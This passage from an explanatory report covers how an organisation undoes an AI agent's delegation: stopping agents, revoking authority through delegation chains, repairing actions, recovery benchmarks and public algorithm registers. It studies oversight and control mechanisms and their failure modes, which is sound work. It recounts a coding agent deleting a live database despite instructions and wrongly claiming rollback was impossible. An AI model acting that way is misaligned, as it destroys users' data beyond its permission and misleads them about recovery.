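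Two organisations can agree on what records to keep without waiting for a standard. If an outside company sent the benefits office's letters, the office could require the company by contract to log the office's delegation identifier with every letter and to keep those logs for as long as claimants can complain.

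## Undoing a delegation

Suppose the head of claims discovers in January 2027 that the case agent has been misreading bank statements since 2 December. It counted transfers between a claimant's own accounts as income, and caseworkers refused some claims on its recommendation. According to her delegation record, she can withdraw the delegation by cancelling the agent's access. But the refused claimants would still be without money, and caseworkers would have to prepare files themselves for the first time in months.

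Undoing a delegation therefore involves four separate acts, each of which needs its own record.

| Act | What it achieves | Record it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | The agent starts nothing new | Running tasks, sub-agents, queued work and open approval requests |
| Revoke its authority | Services refuse to act for it | Every grant, with who gave it to whom |
| Repair what it did | The office removes or offsets the effects | Each action, the state before it and the step that would undo it |
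| Return the decision to people | Staff do the work again | The manual procedure, the staff it needs and the unfinished cases |

### Stopping the agent

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that the controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out did not fully work in any of them. Five of the frameworks let a person approve an action in advance, but in all five the pause held up only that action, while another action from the same step went ahead. If the case agent asked a caseworker to approve a letter and changed the claim file in the same step, the change could go through while she was still deciding. When Khan had AI models drive unmodified frameworks, an action went ahead during a pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On a standard set of customer-service tasks, however, the models made their changes one at a time and did not trigger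 the problem.

According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a proper stop also withdraws all open approval requests. Otherwise, a caseworker who clicks "allow" on a request still on her screen can trigger the action after the stop.

Work that the agent has already handed to another system is harder to stop. Suppose the agent has queued a letter with a mailing service to go out overnight. The office cancels the task, shuts down the agent's program and revokes its token, but the letter still goes out at 2 a.m. because the service checked the token when it accepted the letter. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, argue that none of these three steps proves that an agent's authority has ended. They propose that each service set up a "fence" at the point where an action takes effect, here the posting of the letter. Once the fence is in place, the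 service refuses anything that depends on the withdrawn authority and accounts for everything it had already let through. In their small set of tests, an action scheduled earlier still went through after a cancellation alone, but the fence blocked it.

Their method gives one of three results: the authority has ended, it has not ended, or nobody can tell. If a service does not respond, the result is the third. The office should also record it as unknown, rather than assume that the agent has stopped after a few hours without activity.

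### Revoking authority

The simplest way to revoke a short-lived credential is to let it expire. The letter agent's tokens last five minutes, so it loses access within five minutes once the office stops issuing new ones. Credentials that last longer need a revocation list. The issuer publishes the identifiers of withdrawn credentials, and services refuse any that are listed. A service with an old copy of the list will keep accepting credentials withdrawn since that copy was made.

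Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest a budget for the actions that can slip through:

late actions = actions per minute × (credential lifetime + delay in spreading the news)

If an agent sends two letters a minute, its access tokens last five minutes, and notice that its delegation has been revoked takes one minute to arrive, the agent could still send up to 12 letters after the revocation.

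Delegation chains complicate revocation because an agent can have more than one source of authority. Suppose the appeals team also has an agent that uses the letter agent:

```
head of claims  -> case agent    -> letter agent
head of appeals -> appeals agent -> letter agent
```

The office withdraws the link from the case agent to the letter agent. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, an agent loses its authority only if every chain leading to it used the withdrawn link. Let G be the network of delegations, e the withdrawn link, and reach(G) everyone whom some chain connects to an original source of authority. Then:

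agents that lose authority = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

The backslash means "except those in". Here the result is empty, because the letter agent can still work for the appeals team.

Now suppose the office withdraws the link from the appeals agent at the same time. The letter agent has no chain left and must stop. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately against the original network finds no agent to stop either time, so it lets the letter agent carry on. Liu and colleagues found that combining separate results this way missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases in random networks.

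They also replayed 1,960 withdrawals from test workflows to check two common shortcuts. Revoking everything further down the chain gave the right result in 35.7% of cases. In the rest, it cut off agents that still had a valid chain. Revoking only within one organisation was right in 49.0% of cases, but it failed in all 880 cases where an agent at another organisation should have lost its authority. The workflows were built for the study, so the rates could be quite different in real use.

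Under this rule, one valid chain is enough, so it would not suit an action that needs two approvers. A surviving chain also covers only the work delegated through it. Zhu and Wang require a system to move any continuing task explicitly to the grant that still supports it. Without that step, the letter agent could keep sending the case agent's letters under the appeals team's authority.

To apply these rules, the office has to keep a record of who granted what to whom, not just a list of current permissions. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a data export just before its organisation withdraws a grant to the agent's manager. The export should go ahead if the agent also has an independent grant, but not if its authority came only through the manager. Until the withdrawal, the list of permissions can look the same in both cases.

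Revocation also has limits that record-keeping cannot remove. Zhou and Zhang point out that it cannot by itself cancel a request a service has already received, or take back information someone has already read.

### An undo plan for the case agent

An office can plan its repairs before an agent starts work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible". An action belongs in their "restorable" class only if it meets three conditions:

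- Someone recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever has to restore it can do so without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

Three classes of action are enough for the benefits office. "Erasable" actions meet all three conditions, "compensable" actions need a new action to offset them, and "irreversible" actions leave harm that the office can only limit.

| What the agent did | Class | What the office does | Record it needs |
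|---|---|---|---|
| Saved a draft that nobody has used | Erasable | Removes the draft and keeps later notes by staff | The file before and after the change |
| Put a letter in the queue | Erasable until posting | Deletes it from the queue | The letter's queue number |
| Asked a claimant for unnecessary evidence | Compensable | Sends a correction and cancels the deadline | The letter, address and deadline |
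| Recommended a refusal that a caseworker accepted | Compensable, at least in money | Decides again and pays what it owes | The draft, the decision and the caseworker's reason |
| Sent medical details to the wrong address | Irreversible | Warns the claimant and asks for the letter back | The contents and the address used |
| Read a bank statement without consent | Irreversible | Deletes any copies and tells the account holder | Which statement, when and for which claim |

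The refusals come first because those claimants may be unable to pay their rent. If one of them has already lost a home, back payment would not undo that.

The last row shows a weakness in sorting actions only by what they change. Reading a file changes nothing, so a software tool may class it as harmless, even though the account holder cannot get the lost privacy back.

People can also disagree about the classes. *Can You Undo It?* reports that one of its two researchers reviewed 148 draft ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and that the reviewed ratings matched the drafts in only 75 cases. In 67 of the other 73, the reviewer's rating was more cautious. The office should therefore have someone who didn't write its table check it.

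*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) would require explicit advance authorisation for actions that nobody can compensate for afterwards. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps before an action, so that the person approving the action can inspect them.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of files or data at one moment, which someone can restore later. The data security company Rubrik sells this for AI agents. Its "rewind" function, released in August 2025, can restore files, databases and code after an agent changes them, according to IT Brew (2026). A Rubrik manager warned that bank transfers and other actions outside a customer's own systems are harder to undo.

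Restoring a snapshot can also destroy other people's work. Suppose the agent changes a case file on Monday and a caseworker adds notes from a phone call on Tuesday. If the office restores the file as it was before the agent's change, the notes disappear. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which another edit followed the agent's, and restoring the whole file erased that edit every time. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the snapshot, the agent's version and the current file. It removed only the agent's change when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both had changed the same line, the merge left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

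Rewinding the agent along with the files creates another risk. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both together and lets the agent use what it learned from the failed attempt. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that an agent restored to an earlier point can repeat its outside actions unless the system has recorded which ones took effect. If the office rewound its agent to 10:02, the agent might resend a letter that went to a claimant at 10:03.

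The office should keep old copies of the agent's instructions too. In one experiment in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026), restoring an agent's saved instructions brought back its original behaviour. When researchers hid the old instructions and had an AI write an undo, the original behaviour did not return.

### Compensating actions

In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a method for handling work that cannot simply be erased. It divides a long transaction into smaller steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order. For example, a travel agent that books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car would cancel the hotel, then the flight. The traveller may still have to pay a cancellation fee, and the cancellation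 itself can fail.

An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so developers cannot write the whole sequence of compensating actions in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that logs every tool an agent uses. After an error, the system retries the step or looks for an alternative. If neither works, it goes back through the log and compensates for each completed action.

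In their hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, a rival saga system in one, and an ordinary agent in none. When the researchers switched to a more advanced model, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but the results don't support the idea that a stronger model alone will solve the problem.

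RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action. This would be dangerous at the benefits office. The letter service has no "unsend" command, so RAC could treat sending a letter full of medical details as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi make the safer assumption that an unrecognised action is irreversible.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is stricter still. Its agents repair faults in cloud computing systems and may take only actions that have an undo step. For example, the system replaces a deletion with a move to backup storage. It records completed actions in a stack, and a separate undo agent reverses them, starting with the most recent. STRATUS fixed at least 1.5 times as many faults as other agents in two benchmarks. That figure does not measure how often the undo worked, because the design assumes that undoing an action restores the earlier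 state exactly.

### How well agents recover

Researchers have only recently begun to measure recovery. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found that 27 dealt with rollback and none measured recovery.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) has since tested what agents do when a service completes an action but its confirmation gets lost. Two small open models completed 83.5% of tasks under normal conditions. When the confirmation was lost, they succeeded in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that just tried again duplicated an action in 53.3% of runs. Commercial models showed a similar gap between ordinary tasks and recovery.

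An agent that repairs a refusal by paying the claimant could time out, retry and pay twice. The best protection was for the service to recognise repeated requests. In a test with bank transfers, plain retries succeeded 65% of the time. The rate rose to 100% when each request carried a number that let the service recognise a repeat. These numbers did not prevent duplicates where services ignored them.

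Agents that work by clicking and typing rarely return to an earlier state unless someone tells them to. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) put such agents into error states and tested whether they could restore the state before the error. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, did so less than 1% of the time without being asked. Explicit instructions to recover raised success by about 18 percentage points on average, but even the best models often failed. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since overtaken.

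An agent may also be wrong about what it can recover. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted his live database, although he had told it not to make changes. In messages Lemkin posted online, the agent told him that a rollback would not bring the data back, but he tried one anyway and it worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones.

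If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have rebuilt the database by hand even though a usable backup existed. Bang and colleagues saw the opposite mistake, in which agents continued as though they had restored an earlier screen when they had not. The office's undo plan should name the backup and give the date a staff member last restored data from it.

### Finding the people affected

Once the head of claims has withdrawn the delegation, she needs a list of everyone whose claim the agent handled after 2 December. If every task is linked to the register entry and to a claim, one database query can produce it:

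```
WITH RECURSIVE chain(id) AS (
    SELECT 'BO-0018-v2'
  UNION
    SELECT t.delegation_id
    FROM tasks t
    JOIN chain ON t.delegation_parent_id = chain.id
)
SELECT DISTINCT c.claimant, c.claim_number, c.decision
FROM chain
JOIN tasks  t ON t.delegation_id = chain.id
JOIN events e ON e.delegation_id = t.delegation_id
JOIN claims c ON c.claim_number  = t.claim_number
WHERE e.time >= '2026-12-02';
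```

The first half starts from version 2 of the register entry and collects every task under it, including those passed to the letter agent. The second half finds the actions logged under those tasks since 2 December and looks up the claims they concerned.

The office could then narrow the list to claims for which the agent opened a bank statement. It should not limit the list to refused claims, because other claimants may have received too little money or given up after an unnecessary letter. The query works only while the logs exist, and it would miss a partner who made no claim but whose account the agent read.

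Robodebt shows how large this task can become. The Australian government stopped raising debts based only on income averaging in November 2019. In May 2020 it promised to refund about 470,000 debts, worth A$721 million, that it had based wholly or partly on averaging. Refunding them in full meant officials did not have to work out what each person had really owed, which could have required payslips from years earlier. But they still had to find every debt that had used averaging. The Dutch government similarly decided to reverse every decision DUO had based on its scoring system.

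### Returning the work to people

Staff may do a task less well after working with AI for a while. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known evidence, a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

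All 19 doctors were experienced, so lack of training is an unlikely explanation. But the study did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed over those months. The uncertainty range for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, used a different measure, the share of colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

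Preparing a benefits file is a very different skill, so the office can learn little from the size of the drop. It could measure its own risk by having caseworkers prepare one file in 20 without the agent and recording their time and errors. This would also keep the written procedure up to date and give new staff some practice.

To take work back from the agent, the office needs enough people as well as the right skills. Caseworkers used to spend a third of their time collecting documents. If the office cut its staff by a third after the agent took over that work, it would have to increase its remaining staff by half to take the work back.

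The benefits office may have to undo a delegation with little notice. In 2022 Joanna Redden and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab published a study of 61 automated systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. The reasons included doubts about whether a system worked, legal action, and criticism from journalists and campaigners. The office can schedule its own yearly trial, but a court could order it to switch off the agent at any time. The office should therefore record who would take over the open files that day and which other work they would put aside.

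## Who uses the records and what they cost

The benefits office's undo plan helps only if somebody opens it when the agent goes wrong. People who promote delegation records usually have several readers in mind: auditors, courts, journalists, the people affected by decisions and the organisation's own staff. There is much less evidence about who actually reads them.

### Who reads the records

Published records are easier to count than the people who read them. The Dutch interior ministry, for example, aims to have 1,600 algorithm descriptions published in 2026, according to the government website NL Digital Government. Evidence that people use the records comes mostly from individual cases.

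| Reader | Example of use | What they read |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors | Dutch government auditors checked how ten organisations registered algorithms | 37 register entries |
| Courts | A US judge ruled the cancellation of humanities grants unlawful | Emails, testimony and a ChatGPT spreadsheet, which the plaintiffs had to sue to get |
| Journalists | FedScoop reported that US agencies had deleted answers about safeguards | An updated AI inventory |
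| Affected people | At least two lawyers warned DUO about bias in its checks on students | Possibly the published criteria |
| The organisation's own staff | A Dutch regulator expanded its internal list of algorithms | Its entries in the national register |

The regulator in the last row is the Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM). Its staff told NL Digital Government that the public register had prompted them to ask which algorithms they used and whether these were "up to standard".

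Organisations seem to keep records mainly for themselves. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. Of these, 74% said their organisation kept records to monitor or improve the system's performance, and 65% said it did so to check that the system worked or to find faults. Only 31% mentioned legal or regulatory compliance, and 11% said an outside body had ever queried or challenged the records.

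Affected people are the hardest readers to find. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI and Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024) noted that few regulators were receiving complaints from citizens about algorithms. It suggested this might be because people did not know where organisations used them. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that people do not care.

### Britain's test of understanding and trust

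The Government Digital Service, which runs the UK government's scheme for publishing algorithmic transparency records, says its staff analysed published records in March 2026 to determine how well the records increased public understanding and trust. Its account gives no results, and none seemed to be public by early December. The account mentions only an analysis of records, which could show whether departments write clearly, but finding out what readers understand or trust would require asking them.

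For the UK government's *Complete transparency complete simplicity*, researchers asked members of the public in 2021 what they wanted from such records. They concluded that the records could "slightly increase" understanding and trust, but few people would engage with the subject. Participants wanted the information available and expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them.

Trust is also a doubtful measure of success, because an accurate record of a badly tested system should make readers trust that system less. A better test would be to give people records of a sound system and a faulty one, then check whether they can tell which is which.

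### Mapping a welfare tool from its entry

Experts may get more out of an entry, partly by noticing what it leaves out. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues tested this with one entry from the register of an unnamed Dutch municipality. The entry describes Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility and gives caseworkers a recommendation.

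Six of the study's eight participants joined the mapping workshops: two municipal staff, two researchers from a municipal ombudsman's office and two people from campaign groups. Each received a large map of Avola and the bodies around it, which the study team had drawn mainly from the entry. Participants added what was missing and marked what they did not understand, first alone and then in groups.

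The researchers merged the six maps and applied a method from industrial safety. They listed the losses to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, and traced who was supposed to prevent each one and what information that person received. They then looked for ways in which these controls could fail, and described four scenarios that the entry alone would not have revealed:

- **The caseworker.** The entry stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision. But a caseworker who disagrees with Avola may have to write a justification for quality-control staff to check. Under time pressure, it may be easier to accept a recommendation based on outdated data.
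- **The complaints department.** Complaints go to the caseworker responsible for the case, and the municipality did not track error rates. Staff could settle many complaints one by one without noticing that they had the same cause.
- **The ombudsman.** An internal assessment mentioned "legal tests" of Avola but did not describe them. An ombudsman could not use it to check whether the program applied the law correctly.
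- **The court.** The entry stated that the municipality had assessed the effects on fundamental rights and data protection, but not what it had found. The researchers obtained the rights assessment, which called errors "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. A claimant's lawyer would find little evidence there.

These are possible harms, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights. They also used interviews and internal documents, so an outsider with only the entry could not have worked out all four scenarios. No claimants or caseworkers took part.

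The groups wanted different things from the register. Campaigners asked when the municipality had done its assessments and whether they covered the current version of Avola. The municipality could answer both questions by recording a date and a version number. One of the ombudsman's researchers thought the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power" and cared more about how a decision affected the citizen. De Troya and colleagues cite a related finding from Rotterdam, where the Court of Auditors found it unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform.

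### The dispute over public registers

Amsterdam's and Helsinki's new AI registers had only eight entries between them when the philosopher Luciano Floridi praised them in 2020. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, he argued that the registers showed AI as an ordinary utility that cities could manage openly. He thought a register could improve officials' behaviour even if nobody read it, because "someone may be watching". He conceded that openness might not be enough to create trust, and wanted residents to help design systems before cities introduced them.

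The possibility of being watched does little to deter people who would face no consequences if caught. California's agencies knew their answers would go into a public report, but none reported a high-risk system in the first year.

In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) replied that Floridi was romanticising the registers. The registers covered uncontroversial uses such as library services and parking checks, but omitted the systems most likely to cause harm, in welfare and policing. Amsterdam's register also left out systems that the police and private companies ran on the city's streets. During 2021 the city removed two entries from the register's homepage, including one for a trial that monitored social distancing by analysing how people walked, and Cath and Jansen could not tell why.

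Critics have called enthusiasm for measures such as city AI registers "ethics theater", by analogy with security checks that reassure travellers without protecting them. A register lists systems that a city has already chosen, so it can make a contested system look settled and divert attention from whether the city should use AI at all.

Some contested systems have since appeared in registers. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists "Smart check", a tool that helped staff choose which applications for living-cost support to investigate, although by September 2025 the entry marked it as out of use. The municipality in the mapping study listed Avola as high-risk while still using it. The criticism that registers make systems look settled is harder to answer, because an entry normally has no place to record opposition. A field for open complaints, court cases and rejected alternatives would at least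 show readers that people disagreed.

In *Algorithm Registers*, Nieuwenhuizen (2025) examined Dutch practice through 33 policy documents and interviews with 27 people at public bodies, oversight authorities and watchdog groups. She found that public bodies disclosed information selectively and that the watchdogs and authorities did not find the registers useful. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment, according to the summary of her study by Peljto and colleagues. But she also called the registers "a meaningful box-ticking exercise" and found that registration could discipline organisations, because staff had to consider whether a system was justified, what law allowed it and how to manage its risks.

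An organisation could get that benefit from a private form. If the form is published, someone may dispute the answers, and ACM's experience suggests that publication can also prompt staff to do work they had put off. However, the evidence for the disciplining effect comes from interviews, some of them with organisations that want the effect to be real. Nobody has compared organisations that register their algorithms with similar ones that do not.

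Copeland and Glaberson, who had requested the data behind California's first report, argued in CalMatters in July 2026 that disclosure laws start from the premise that agencies may use automated systems, then build an expensive bureaucracy around them, which makes the systems a normal part of government. They also warned that disclosure lets agencies describe their technology in flattering terms. In New York, the police department's inspector general and outside groups found that the police had responded to a disclosure law with vague descriptions of their surveillance tools.

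Yet their own criticism of California relied on a disclosure, because the agencies' answer of "no" was a definite statement they could disprove. The next report did list some systems. In the humanities case, the plaintiffs likewise had the US government's claim that it had given the court its full record to disprove.

A false "no" can be more useful to critics than a vague truth such as "the tool supports officers in their work", because they can disprove the "no". Forms that require a number, a date or a yes-or-no answer give critics more to test, especially if a named person is accountable for the answers. In Britain a senior official in each public body is responsible for the accuracy of its records, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026), but nobody outside the body reviews or verifies them.

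Copeland and Glaberson are right that disclosure alone doesn't stop a harmful system, and California's law has no penalty for a false answer. But a legislature that wanted to ban such systems would need to find them, so a register and a ban can work together. Their objection is strongest where registration is the only duty and officials treat a completed entry as permission to keep using the system.

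### How record-keeping changes the work

Keeping a record can also change the work it describes. In 1993 Philip Agre used the word "capture" for the way organisations rearrange work so that computers can track it. Chappidi and colleagues apply his idea to records meant to make algorithmic systems accountable, and call the result "accountability capture".

Suppose the benefits office wants to know whether caseworkers really read the case agent's recommendations. Agre's five phases might look like this.

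| Phase | What happens | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | Someone divides the work into basic units | A review consists of opening a file, reading it and deciding |
| Articulation | Someone sets out how the units fit together | A proper review lasts at least three minutes |
| Imposition | The organisation gets people to work that way | Managers tell caseworkers about the minimum |
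| Instrumentation | The organisation installs the means to record it | Software logs when a file opens and when the caseworker decides |
| Elaboration | The organisation stores, analyses and reuses the records | Managers compare caseworkers' times and adjust the minimum |

Reading is hard to log, so the office measures how long a file stays open. A caseworker can open the file, answer emails for three minutes and accept the recommendation unread. The log would show a proper review that never took place. Chappidi and colleagues describe a similar problem with rules requiring office attendance. Some employees tapped their cards at the entrance and left soon afterwards, which is known as "coffee badging". Amazon responded by requiring a visit to last at least two hours, which meant tracking employees more closely.

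In the survey, 58 of the 100 respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those 58 considered the changes positive. Twenty-two said employees had changed their behaviour, often as intended, for example by recording customers' details more carefully. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade the record-keeping. One described colleagues who made "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversed them after the audit.

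The survey can't show how common these effects are in general. Chappidi and colleagues recruited respondents through a paid online platform, and most respondents had five years' experience or less. Respondents described their own organisations, and there was no comparison group. The questions covered every kind of record about an algorithmic system, so a legal duty to record delegations might have different effects. Still, the reports of evasion are a good reason to check records against a sample of the work.

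### What the records cost

The most visible burden is staff time. When the UK tested its standard in 2022, a team preparing one record attended an introductory session and a workshop, wrote a draft with help from two government units, and then attended an evaluation workshop, according to the UK government's *Piloting the national algorithmic transparency standard* (2022). If each record took five working days, the 125 records Britain had published by April 2026 would have taken 625 days, or about three years of one person's time. That is little for a national government, but it may be a lot for a small public body with one suitable employee. A lack of expertise or resources probably explains the thin answers in Avola's rights assessment at the Dutch municipality. The people who do this work are often not the ones who benefit, as Grudin observed of shared software.

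Records about a system can also harm employees, because they show how people use it. In the survey, 47% of respondents said their organisation used such records to monitor or improve staff performance. Some reported that colleagues had become depressed or less focused, and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". The benefits office could limit this harm by using review times only to check whether the delegation works as described, and by forbidding managers to use them in appraisals.

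Records can expose other people too. In the survey, 41% said their organisation recorded information about the system's users, and 29% about employees of other organisations. An organisation unsure what an auditor will want may collect everything, which conflicts with the data protection principle of keeping only what is needed. But deleting data can make a system harder to check. Chappidi and colleagues cite a British police force whose face recognition system deleted the images of people it did not match. The deletion protected those people's privacy but made it harder to assess whether the system was fair.

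Publishing details of a system can help people get round it. ACM's staff told NL Digital Government that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms so that the companies it supervises can't use the details to escape scrutiny. The UK is also weighing transparency against cyber threats, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. Even private logs carry risks. In 2021 a serious flaw in log4j, a widely used logging program, left many systems that used it open to attack.

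The last drawback is that staff start writing the records to satisfy the auditor. They may choose the safest wording, copy a justification that passed last time or correct the figures just before an inspection. These records take as long to keep as accurate ones and can mislead the next manager who relies on them.

### What automation makes cheaper

Software can do part of this work. In the survey, 87% of respondents said their organisation recorded information about its system automatically, but 47% said it still kept some records by hand. The manual records that respondents mentioned most often were about the system's design and updates.

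| Cost | With automatic records | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Entering facts | Falls | Software can copy the model version, the time and the agent's permissions |
| Explaining the delegation | Changes little | The delegator has to supply the reason |
| Reading the records | Grows | There are far more of them |
| Monitoring of workers | Grows | Software notes every click, including ones nobody would write down |
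| Exposure of personal data and security details | Grows | More copies exist, in more places |
| Editing before an audit | Falls, if the log is tamper-evident | The log keeps both the change and its reversal |

Storage is usually a small part of the cost. Suppose the benefits office's agents produce 100,000 events a day. Mishra and Sharad measured an average of 588 bytes per event with delegation identifiers. At that size, a year's events would take up about 21 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But reviewing 1% of the events for 30 seconds each would take a person more than eight hours every day. Recordings of an agent's screen would need much more space. Chappidi and colleagues cite mobile apps that generated gigabytes of audit data within minutes.

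An AI system could also draft the register entry, including a plausible reason. This would save the most time but could remove the main benefit Nieuwenhuizen found, which came from making staff think about whether a system was justified. A director could approve a fluent draft without reading it, which would leave the justification to the AI as well.

The benefits office should therefore let software fill in the version, dates and permissions, and leave the reason and limits for the director to write. It could collect less data about its caseworkers if an independent reviewer checked 50 completed files a month for anything the caseworker had missed in the agent's recommendation. This would take more of the reviewer's time than logging when caseworkers open files, but a caseworker could not pass the check by leaving a file open.
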